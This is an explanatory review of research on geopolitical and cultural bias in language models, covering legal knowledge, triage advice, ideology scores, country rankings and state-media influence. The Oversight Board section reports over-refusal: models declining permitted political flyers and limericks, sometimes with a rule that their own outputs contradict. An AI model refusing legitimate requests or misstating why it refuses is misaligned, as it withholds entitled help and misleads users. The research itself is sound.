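DeepSeek also allocated the least of the four models in most areas. That is odd because each budget should add up to 100%, and the study doesn't report whether they did. The one result that fits the expected divide is that DeepSeek allocated less to gender equality than the American models did. This result is weaker evidence because a model that allocates less to most areas will probably allocate less to gender equality too. The table of statistical tests leaves gender equality out.

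Some of the study's test results for Spain are higher than the test allows. For each area, the study used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the values from lowest to highest and checks whether some models' values tend to rank higher than others'. The result, H, cannot exceed the number of values minus one, so with 24 budgets per country the maximum is 23. For Spain, the study reports 49.5 for justice, 35.9 for housing and 33.6 for migration.

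The researchers must have entered each budget line as a separate value. Justice has four lines, which would give 96 values and at most 95 degrees of freedom. But lines from the same budget are not independent, because the model set them together and more money for one leaves less for the others. The reported significance levels are therefore unreliable.

The largest difference, in the share for Spanish pensions, is clear without these tests. Claude gave them between 24% and 26% in all six runs, and GPT-4o's average and standard deviation imply that none of its runs reached 14%. If the two models had the same tendencies, one model's six shares would all exceed the other's six in only about 2 of every 924 experiments.

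### Questions with a right answer

Tests of legal knowledge avoid the problem of judging a proposal against reality. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents short cases that mention no country and gives the outcome of each under the law of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and on a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

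The 6,149 questions cover 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. Some ask for the outcome in one named country. Others ask for the correct combination of outcomes in all three places, or ask the model to match each place to its outcome from a list of possible ones.

| Model | One country named | Correct combination | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
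| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% |

When the question named the country, the leading models were almost always right. The scores somewhat overstate their ability, because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other models, including earlier versions of GPT and Gemini, agreed on the answer. This would have removed many of the questions that models find hard. Legal reviewers then checked the remaining questions.

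Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching questions that models often know the rules but attach them to the wrong country. Llama's results fit this explanation, since it was right about California 78% of the time and about China only 42%. GPT-5.6's results fit it less well. It was right about each place in 47–51% of cases and about all three in 44%, so it usually got everything right or everything wrong. If it had been mixing up two places, it would often have got the third right. A problem with the answer format could explain this pattern better, and Gemini's scores are similar.

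The developer's home country did matter for some models. With one country named, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96% on Chinese law, 86% on Californian law and 73% on German law, while Llama scored 95–97% on all three. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of Chinese tax practice, also finds that Chinese models do better on Chinese tax terms and policies.

Exact amounts are harder for models than legal principles. Medicaid is the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and each state sets its own income limits. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without web search, for three of these limits in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Feng changed only the name of the place in each question and compared the 153 answers with official figures.

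The models gave the right limit for pregnant women and infants in 48–68% of answers, but the right limit for parents in only 21–28%. Feng asked each model every question twice and counted a mix-up between states only if the model gave the same wrong figure both times. By that count, GPT gave another state's current figure for 25 of the 153 questions, and Claude for 10. In one case, GPT gave New York's limit for infants when asked for New Mexico's.

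Claude's answer for parents in Oklahoma was 41%, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's own in 2018, so the answer may have been for the right state but the wrong year. Feng excluded such cases by checking every wrong answer against the state's own figures back to 2018. Without that check, this kind of error would have looked much more common, with counts of 47 for GPT and 37 for Claude.

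Feng's results cover American states, but the same design would work for pension ages or unemployment benefits across Europe. If a model gave a Spanish user the wrong figure, the test would show whether that figure was another country's or several years out of date.

### Applying the right country's system

Knowing a country's rules is of little use if the model applies another country's. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as taxes, pensions and labour protection. When the models were told to give a single answer, 74.5% of the replies in English described the American system, and 53.3% of those in Chinese described China's. Changing the language shifted all seven models in the same direction. Without the instruction to give a single answer, the replies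 in English often compared several countries or stayed general, which is safer for a German who writes in English.

The assumed country can also affect medical advice, because health systems differ in where they expect patients to go first. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times each. The patient was 38 and had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. The model rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every language, but how often it recommended an emergency room varied:

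| Language | No location given | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The rate fell from 30% to 7% when the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, and to zero when it placed the patient in Mumbai. Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and then follows that country's medical customs. The model might therefore tell someone who describes these symptoms in Hindi in San Francisco to see a doctor, when it would more often send an English speaker to hospital.

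Naming a location clearly affects the model's advice, but inferences about the patient's country can't fully explain the differences between languages. When every patient was in the United States, the model still recommended an emergency room more than twice as often in Chinese as in English. It may have inferred that a Chinese speaker there has no regular doctor, or the language may affect how cautious its advice is in some other way. Wong tested one model on one set of symptoms and did not ask doctors in any of the countries what they would have advised, so recommending an emergency room more often is not necessarily better advice.

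## How models from different regions judge political figures and countries

A chatbot can describe a country's laws accurately and still give a one-sided account of its politics. An answer about Edward Snowden, the American contractor who leaked documents on government surveillance in 2013, may focus on the privacy debate he started or on the secrets he gave away, and both accounts can be accurate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compares how 19 models from the United States, Europe, China, Russia and the Middle East describe 3,991 public figures. The answers date from November and December 2024, so the models are now about two years old.

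### From a description to a score

The researchers took the names from Pantheon, a database of famous people drawn from Wikipedia. They kept people who were born after 1850, did not die before 1920 and have a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). More than half are politicians or military figures. The rest include activists, economists, writers and at least one footballer.

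Each model described each person in every one of the six languages that it supports. The 2024 preprint of the study shows how this worked for Snowden, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering in English:

1. The researchers wrote "Tell me about Edward Snowden" and gave no hint that they were interested in opinions. Claude replied that he had leaked classified information about surveillance programmes and that this had "sparked a global debate about privacy".
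2. GPT-4o checked the description against Wikipedia's summary in the same language. The researchers discarded refusals and descriptions that didn't match, about 14% of all answers.
3. In a new conversation, they showed Claude its own text as something that "someone" had written. They asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude chose "neutral".
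4. They converted the scale to numbers from 0 to 1, which gave Snowden 0.5.

To compare how models rate groups of people, not just individuals, the researchers used GPT-4 to assign ideological tags to each person based on their English Wikipedia summary. The 61 tags come from the Manifesto Project, which classifies political parties' promises. Snowden's tags include support for freedom and human rights, and criticism of the United States. Claude's 0.5 for him therefore counted towards its average for everyone with those tags.

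This procedure avoids several faults of the questionnaires in earlier studies. The first prompt resembles something users ask, and the model can answer at any length and in any terms. The researchers didn't have to decide in advance which issues matter or what counts as left and right.

Each model rated its own text, so the score still mixes how positive the text was with how generously the model rated it. Jais, a model from the United Arab Emirates, rated its description of Snowden "very positive", or 1. Its text may have been warmer than Claude's, or Jais may have given a similar text a higher rating. Buyl and colleagues considered using one model to rate all the texts but decided against it because that would introduce that model's own politics. Having every model rate every text would have cost too much, though they could have done it for a small sample.

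Another weakness is that GPT-4 assigned the tags from English Wikipedia summaries, and nobody checked them systematically. Results about "human rights" figures therefore depend on which people an American model tagged that way.

### Which values go with which group

Most scores were positive, and some models rated nearly everyone higher than others did, so the researchers subtracted the overall average for each tag and for each group of models. The resulting scores are relative. If Western models have a low score for Marxists, they portray Marxists less favourably than other regions' models do, but not necessarily unfavourably.

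| Answers | What set them apart |
|---|---|
| Models from Western countries | More favourable to supporters of human rights, equality and minority groups; less favourable to supporters of nationalisation and Marxism |
| Models from Russia | More favourable to supporters of nationalisation, Marxism and traditional morality |
| Models from China | Less favourable to critics of China |
| Models from Arabic-speaking countries | More favourable to supporters of centralised government; less favourable to supporters of human rights, equality and peace |
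| In English, French or Spanish | More favourable to supporters of human rights, equality, environmental protection and limits on growth |
| In Russian | More favourable to supporters of nationalisation and state control of the economy, and to critics of the West |
| In Chinese | More favourable to supporters of China and of supply-side economics (helping businesses to produce more, for example through tax breaks) |
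| In Arabic | More favourable to supporters of free markets |

The models from Arabic-speaking countries differed most from the others, but there were only two of them, Jais and the Saudi model Silma. Both are small, and they answered only in Arabic and English.

The contrast over nationalisation may have little to do with economic policy, although it looks like a Western preference for markets. Soviet leaders supported nationalisation as well as Marxism and the Soviet Union, so a model that portrays them badly because of their repression will also score low on nationalisation. Comparing only elected politicians, such as Clement Attlee, whose government nationalised Britain's coal mines and railways, would help to separate attitudes to nationalisation from attitudes to repression. Even a real preference for markets would not be specifically American, since Sweden and Germany are market economies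 too.

The free-market result applies to answers in Arabic, not to models from Arab developers. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, a PsyPost article on the study, attributes it to models from Arabic-speaking countries and describes Chinese models in general as favouring economic control. Buyl and colleagues report a preference for economic control in answers in Russian, and a preference for central planning in one Chinese model, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, compared with other Chinese models.

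Judgments of individual people differed most between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the developer's country and the language differ in this comparison, so it can't show how much each contributed.

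The regional averages have a milder version of the same problem, because the Russian models answered only in Russian and English, while several Western models answered in all six languages. Comparing the regions in English alone would be fairer, because it is the only language that all 19 models support.

*State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked the same questions in Chinese than in English. A Taiwanese user who writes in Chinese to an American chatbot may therefore get a more favorable account of Beijing than an American writing in English.

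### Models from the same country

American models differ in how they judge political figures, so a model does not simply take on its country's politics. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than the other American models to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. Buyl and colleagues found Meta's models closer to Gemini, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's closer to Grok.

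That last result fits poorly with Grok's later reputation as an outlier. It may partly reflect the method, which compared each model with the rest of the American group. If Gemini is far to one side, it shifts the group's average, so several quite different models will all seem to lean the other way.

The Chinese models also differed from one another. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than the others to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more supportive of China and Russia relative to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest this may be because Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad.

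More recent models also vary. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Some Chinese models openly criticised the Chinese government, even though Chinese companies must follow state rules on political content. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the UN and international organisations.

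### Does a model reflect its creators?

The title of Buyl and colleagues' study claims more than the data can show. The researchers knew where each company is based and found that models from different regions describe political figures differently, but they didn't measure what any developer believes. A company's location is related to the text it trains on, the languages it supports, the people who rate its models' answers and the laws it must obey. Any of these could produce a regional pattern without anyone at the company wanting it. Buyl and colleagues accept this in the body of the paper, saying they did not try to identify causes.

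Training text is one possible reason models from different regions judge political figures and countries differently. *State media control influences large language models* links models' output to government control of the media. A developer that collects as much Chinese text as it can will also collect a lot of state media, regardless of its location or its staff's views.

Post-training is another source of these differences. Silma's developers started from Gemma, an open Google model, yet Silma landed at the opposite end of the study's main axis from Google's Gemini. Gemma and Gemini are different models, but much of that distance probably comes from the training Silma's developers added.

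Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, directly tested the effect of post-training by comparing the base model and finished assistant for seven small open models from American, French and Chinese companies. Each test described an incident between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the aircraft strayed there by mistake. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied the order of the countries and which one was the aggressor.

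Researchers measured the odds that a model would choose China over another country. The odds were close to even for Qwen 2.5's base model, but about 18 to 1 in China's favour for the finished assistant. In six of the seven model families, post-training shifted the model in the direction one might expect from its origin. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

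Six out of seven is suggestive, but chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight. Qwen was also the only finished Chinese model that clearly favoured China. The figures for the French model, Mistral, are unreliable because in English it seldom gave either of the permitted answers.

The Western models did not seem to favour their own countries much either. They were most negative about China when it was paired with Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least negative when it was paired with the United States. Mistral favoured France only when the incidents were described in French, and disfavoured it when they were described in English.

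These results show that a change occurs during post-training, but not that a company intended it. Training a model to be more helpful or to refuse less may accidentally change how the model judges countries. Base models may also have preferences that a multiple-choice test does not detect, so the results do not rule out an effect of state media in the training text.

Regional differences between models are clearest when they judge people and governments that states argue about. On other subjects, the developer's country matters much less. A Chinese and an American model can agree about divorce but disagree about a Hong Kong dissident. The Economist found that the developer's country predicted models' values poorly, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found American values in Chinese models.

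### Can anyone define neutrality?

Ozerov's test scores each answer from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, takes the side of government authority, or presents the government favourably from what he calls a Western liberal-democratic perspective. He is open about this choice, but a reader in Beijing would probably consider different answers neutral.

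Buyl and colleagues think this problem has no solution. They compare models with one another and decline to call any of them biased, because bias would have to be a departure from some neutral position. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". He argues that people from different cultures disagree about what would be neutral on a given issue, and that a model can present several viewpoints but still has to choose what to emphasise. For example, introducing Snowden as a "whistleblower" gives a different impression from introducing him as a "former contractor".

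If neutrality has no agreed meaning, a law requiring AI to be neutral lets whoever is in power define neutrality. Humphreys (2025), in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, sees this in an American executive order of July 2025. The order told companies that want government contracts to keep their AI free of "top-down ideological bias", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example. Buyl and colleagues would rather have companies disclose the choices that shape a model's politics, and have regulators stop a few companies from dominating the market. De Bie compares this to press freedom, which protects newspapers without requiring them to be neutral.

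Buyl and colleagues also present their results as evidence that neutrality depends on culture and ideology, but models would disagree in the same way if a neutral position existed and most of them missed it. Similarly, courts can recognise some trials as unfair even though people disagree about what a fair trial requires.

Researchers can test for some failures of neutrality without agreeing on the right answer. Bladon and Bent's scenarios swap the countries but keep the facts the same. A model that excuses an airspace violation by China but condemns the same act by Japan is applying different standards to the two countries, and people in both countries can see that. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, its preference for China shrank by roughly a third to a half, depending on the question.

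This kind of consistency is only part of what people mean by neutrality. It doesn't determine how to open a description of Snowden, who has no equivalent in another country to swap in. It also works badly for disputes such as Taiwan's status, where people disagree about the history itself and swapping the names would change the facts. De Bie is right that a model has to make choices in these cases. Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for invented incidents or two countries' versions of the same policy, and a regulator could test for it.

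### Making models choose between countries

The *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, published in 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, uses a much blunter method. It shows a model two countries and asks which one's growing influence it would welcome more, or which one it trusts more to be a force for good. The model gives a brief reason and picks one. Every pair appears in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first option cancels out.

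A statistical model called Bradley–Terry then turns the choices into a ranking, in the same way that chess ratings turn results into a ranking of players. If countries A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that the model picks A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If two countries have equal ratings, the model is expected to choose each one 50% of the time. It should choose the higher-rated country about 64% of the time when the lead is 100 points, and about 91% when it is 400. A large lead means that the model chooses one country over another very consistently, not that its preference is strong. A model with a very slight preference for Norway over Denmark would give the two countries very different ratings if it chose Norway every time.

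The dashboard built by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) ranks countries separately for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They report clear differences in who AI systems favour, trust and want to see succeed. But only one of the four models is Chinese, so a difference between DeepSeek and the others could come from the company as easily as from the country.

An earlier result, obtained with similar methods, suggests that models do not necessarily favour their home country. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the 2025 paper on which the dashboard builds. That paper inferred how GPT-4o values the lives of people of eleven nationalities. Nigerians ranked first, followed by Pakistanis and Indians, and Americans ranked last, at about a twentieth of the value of Nigerians. The post also notes that several critics have disputed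 the paper. Valuing lives differs from trusting governments, but this ranking came from an American company's model and is hard to see as a reflection of American patriotism.

A forced choice can reveal a leaning that a balanced answer would hide, but it can't show whether that leaning would appear in ordinary use, where a model can decline to compare Norway with Nigeria. The dashboard excludes refusals, so a model that refuses most comparisons could be ranked on the few it answers. The question about influence is also ambiguous. A model might choose a small country because that country has so little influence now, so a low rank for the United States or China wouldn't necessarily indicate less trust in either.

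*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) gave models a neutral account of a historical event and two countries' views of it. Instead of favoring one view, the models could answer that both were equally correct or that both were wrong. The study still found clear bias among the four models, which came from the United States, China and Russia.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it chooses can greatly change the result. When Bladon and Bent asked for a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen picked China about as often as the other country, although the underlying probabilities still leaned towards China. Gemma went from mildly to strongly against China. A user who asks for a one-word verdict on a dispute between two countries may therefore get a different answer from one who asks the same model to explain its reasoning.

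## Governments' speech restrictions in chatbot answers

A chatbot can side with a government by refusing to help its critics or by leaving out what they say. In Thailand, insulting the king can lead to 15 years in prison. An Australian who asks an American company's model for a flyer criticising the king breaks no law at home, but the model may still refuse and mention the Thai law, applying a norm that is neither American nor Australian.

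A restriction like this can get into a model in several ways. It may be inherited from pretraining text that a government had already shaped by spreading its own message or removing criticism. It may be trained in during post-training, even by accident, as when a model that has learned to avoid danger treats any criticism of the Thai king as dangerous. Or a government may legally require the company to restrict answers. The company can comply by selecting the training text, through post-training or with a filter, so a legally required restriction may also be trained in. Users see much the same refusal in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, better training text would not remove a filter.

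### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no part in this research.

In March 2026, the researchers asked each model for two kinds of political criticism. One request included "There is a protest in [place]" and "Make me a flyer critiquing [target]". The other asked for a limerick satirising the target. The Board calls five of the places restrictive (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) because they have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. It calls the other five permissive (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) because they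 have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them.

Each place had four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution such as the House of Lords or China's Communist Party, and the government as a whole. The researchers made every request for a flyer or limerick five times, for a total of about 4,000. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address and reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, hosted mainly in the United States. They switched off the extra content filters in these services, so the refusals came from the models themselves. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal.

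On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. The Board gives separate figures for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
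| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The developer's home country explains little of this, since DeepSeek's models had gaps similar to those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama. Google's two models also differed, with Gemini 3 Pro refusing 30% of the requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refusing none. Both probably learned from much of the same web text, so that text alone can't explain the difference. Post-training may have made Gemini 3 Pro more likely to refuse, or it may have removed a tendency to refuse that Gemini 3 Flash had learned from the web text.

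After accounting for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The interval is wide partly because the analysis compared only ten places, regardless of how many answers the models gave about each. The Board stresses that it used few prompts, could not determine the causes and did not aim for conclusive findings about any one model.

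### The Thai king, Taiwan and Turkey

Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five requested flyers against Britain's King Charles but refused four of the five against Thailand's king and all five against Cambodia's. In one refusal, it wrote that it was "unable to generate content that critiques the King of Thailand" or breaks laws against lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch.

Claude Sonnet refused to write any of the flyers against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince and China's president, Xi Jinping, but wrote all of those against King Charles and Donald Trump. It once explained its refusal to criticise Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, as a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but its flyers against Trump show that it followed no such rule. As the Board points out, a model's explanation for a refusal is not a reliable account of the cause. Gemini's mention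 of Thai law shows that the model connects the king with that law, but not that the law caused the refusal.

Some of the results do not match local speech laws. Taiwan protects political criticism, yet Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four places with permissive speech laws. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively. In Turkey, insulting the president is a crime and prosecutors regularly bring charges, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan.

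Taiwan's politics are delicate mainly because China claims the island. A model that learned in training to be cautious about internationally sensitive subjects in general might refuse questions about them, and its refusal might have little to do with any particular country's speech laws.

### What the models advised about protests

The researchers also asked the models three yes-or-no questions about leaders and institutions: whether they had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them, and whether the user should support them. The models refused to answer 41% of these questions for both groups of places. They also refused nearly all requests to justify or joke about violence, at similar rates for both groups.

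When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. But they were also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Llama accounted for much of both results. Whenever it answered about restrictive places, it advised against supporting the authorities, nearly always because of human rights. Yet it also answered that there was no good reason to protest against many of the same authorities, including Xi and Erdoğan.

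DeepSeek's models answered differently when the question was about China. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions, and DeepSeek-R1 was in 84% of its 56. R1 was favourable to the Turkish authorities in only 2% of its answers. Both models always said there were no good reasons to protest against Chinese leaders or institutions. R1 sometimes said there were good reasons to protest against the Saudi crown prince, so a general reluctance to encourage protest can't explain the answers about China.

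### Refusing for the user's safety

Llama's advice would make sense as a way to keep the user out of prison. Someone can consider a government bad and still advise a friend not to march against it. The Board found 232 answers that there was no good reason to protest in a restrictive place, and 133 of them (57%) mentioned "risk" in their reasoning. For permissive places, 18 of 145 such answers (12%) did. Board member Suzor likewise notes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that most of this advice was based on safety and legal danger and did not praise the government. He adds that poor checking by the companies could explain many of the findings without any deliberate censorship.

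The wording of the flyer request makes this explanation more plausible. "There is a protest in Thailand" suggests that the user is in Thailand, or at least that somebody will hand out the flyer there. The Australian address would have made no difference, because a model reached in this way normally receives only the text of the request. The Board warns that people in Brisbane protesting against events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help, but it never requested a flyer for a protest in Brisbane.

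The limerick request doesn't mention a protest, so it is a better test than the flyer request of whether models apply the speech restrictions of a foreign target's country. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers, which we would expect whether they refused for safety reasons or to avoid political activism.

User safety doesn't fully explain the refusals. Criticising Taiwan's president in Taiwan is legal and fairly safe, but Claude Sonnet refused to write four of the five flyers against him. Citing a nonexistent rule about world leaders is also an odd way to protect users. To protect them from arrest, a chatbot could mention the risk, ask where they live, or write the flyer and add a warning.

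Researchers could help determine whether a chatbot refuses to write flyers against the Thai king because protesters would be in danger or because it has learned that the king is above criticism. They could ask for flyers against the Thai king and against King Charles, each for protests in Bangkok and in Brisbane. If danger causes the refusals, the chatbot should refuse a flyer against the Thai king for Bangkok but write one for Brisbane, whereas if it has learned that he is above criticism, it should refuse both. Some governments also punish their critics' relatives, so the prompt should say that the user is an Australian without family in Thailand.

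A further check would be to ask for a flyer praising the king. A model that avoids all political material should refuse, whereas one that avoids only criticism of the king should write it. These tests would show what triggers a refusal, but not who is responsible for it. The companies could say more about that than outsiders can, but Meta declined to comment and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) *Fortune* article, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

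The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is safety, a company can train the model to ask about the user's situation before it refuses. If the cause is deference learned from the training text, the company would have to change that text or use post-training aimed at counteracting the deference.

### Tracing state media into the training text

Researchers can study inherited influence more directly because some pretraining text is public. *State media control influences large language models*, by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, combines six studies, the first five about China. The team gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They then searched for copies of these articles among the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public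 collection of web pages for training models.

To find copies, they compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents. Let *a* and *b* be lists of how often each sequence occurs in two documents. Their cosine similarity is:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The dot means multiplying the two counts for each sequence and adding the results, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *a*. Two documents with no sequence in common score 0, and identical documents score 1. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences, each used once, and share 20, the score is 20 / (10 × 10), or 0.2. The team used 0.2 as the threshold for a match because documents that only discuss the same subject seldom share so many exact sequences.

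More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied so much of the text. A developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

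OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether their models had memorised phrases from the state-coordinated articles. They gave five models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of those articles and checked how the models continued. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models were therefore probably trained on this material, but the test doesn't show whether it affected the opinions they express.

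### Adding state media to a model

To measure the effect on a model's answers, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They trained separate versions on government-scripted articles, on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same period, and on general Chinese web pages. They then gave each version the same basic training to act as an assistant.

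GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's and judged which were more favourable to the government. It chose the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the extra text made no difference. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the one trained on the same number of general web pages still answered that it is an autocracy.

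This experiment is the section's best evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the text and kept the rest of the training the same. However, they concentrated the articles at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, and they do not know how closely this resembles how companies train their models. The brief assistant training was also in English and far less extensive than commercial post-training, which might have weakened or strengthened the effect.

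The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. If commercial models had learned from similar text, we would expect their answers to be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

### Local languages and press freedom

The team found this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each had come from. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

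On questions about China, a language model judge rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Results were similar for real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party. These percentages don't measure how much more favourable the Chinese answers were. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press report by Tang (2026), gives an example of the difference. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied in English that it is generally not considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy.

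People who write in Chinese may also think better of China's government for reasons unrelated to state media. To see whether press freedom matters, the team studied 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little, or the local-language answer was slightly more critical.

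The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same local languages, so the pattern isn't just a result of some languages producing more favourable answers about every government. But countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth and in how much text they have online, and a correlation across 37 countries can't fully separate these influences. Waight and colleagues don't consider any one of their six studies decisive, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. They also replicated the memorisation, language and cross-country results with the newest models available when the paper came out in 2026.

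English text also includes state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that outlets under editorial control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in web archives in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These are shares of state media, not of all English text. Using English as the neutral comparison may still understate the influence of governments that publish heavily in it.

### Inherited or trained in?

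The results seem to contradict those of Bladon and Bent, who found that most base models were close to neutral about China and that clear preferences appeared only after post-training. But their main figures come from prompts in English, where Chinese state media in the training data should have the least effect. When Bladon and Bent asked the base models about the same incidents in Chinese, all seven became somewhat more favourable to China. Two of these results are unreliable, because Mistral's base model rarely gave a permitted answer and GLM's may already have had some post-training. In the other five, the odds of choosing China rose by 6% to 38%.

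These shifts are in the direction that inheritance predicts, but they are tiny compared with the 18-fold change in odds that post-training produced in Qwen. The two teams also asked different kinds of questions. Open questions about Xi or the Communist Party let the model repeat phrases it learned from state media, while a forced choice about an invented airspace violation does not. Both teams can therefore be right, because a model can learn a government's account of itself in pretraining, and post-training can determine which side the model takes in a dispute.

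Chatbots can inherit a government's influence without anyone targeting AI companies. Tang reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though the researchers expect future attempts. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning researcher in Barcelona who took no part in the work, suggested to Tang that developers stop treating thousands of copies of one official account as independent voices. This would reduce the repetition but could not restore criticism that censors had already removed from the web.

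### Political censorship in models from China

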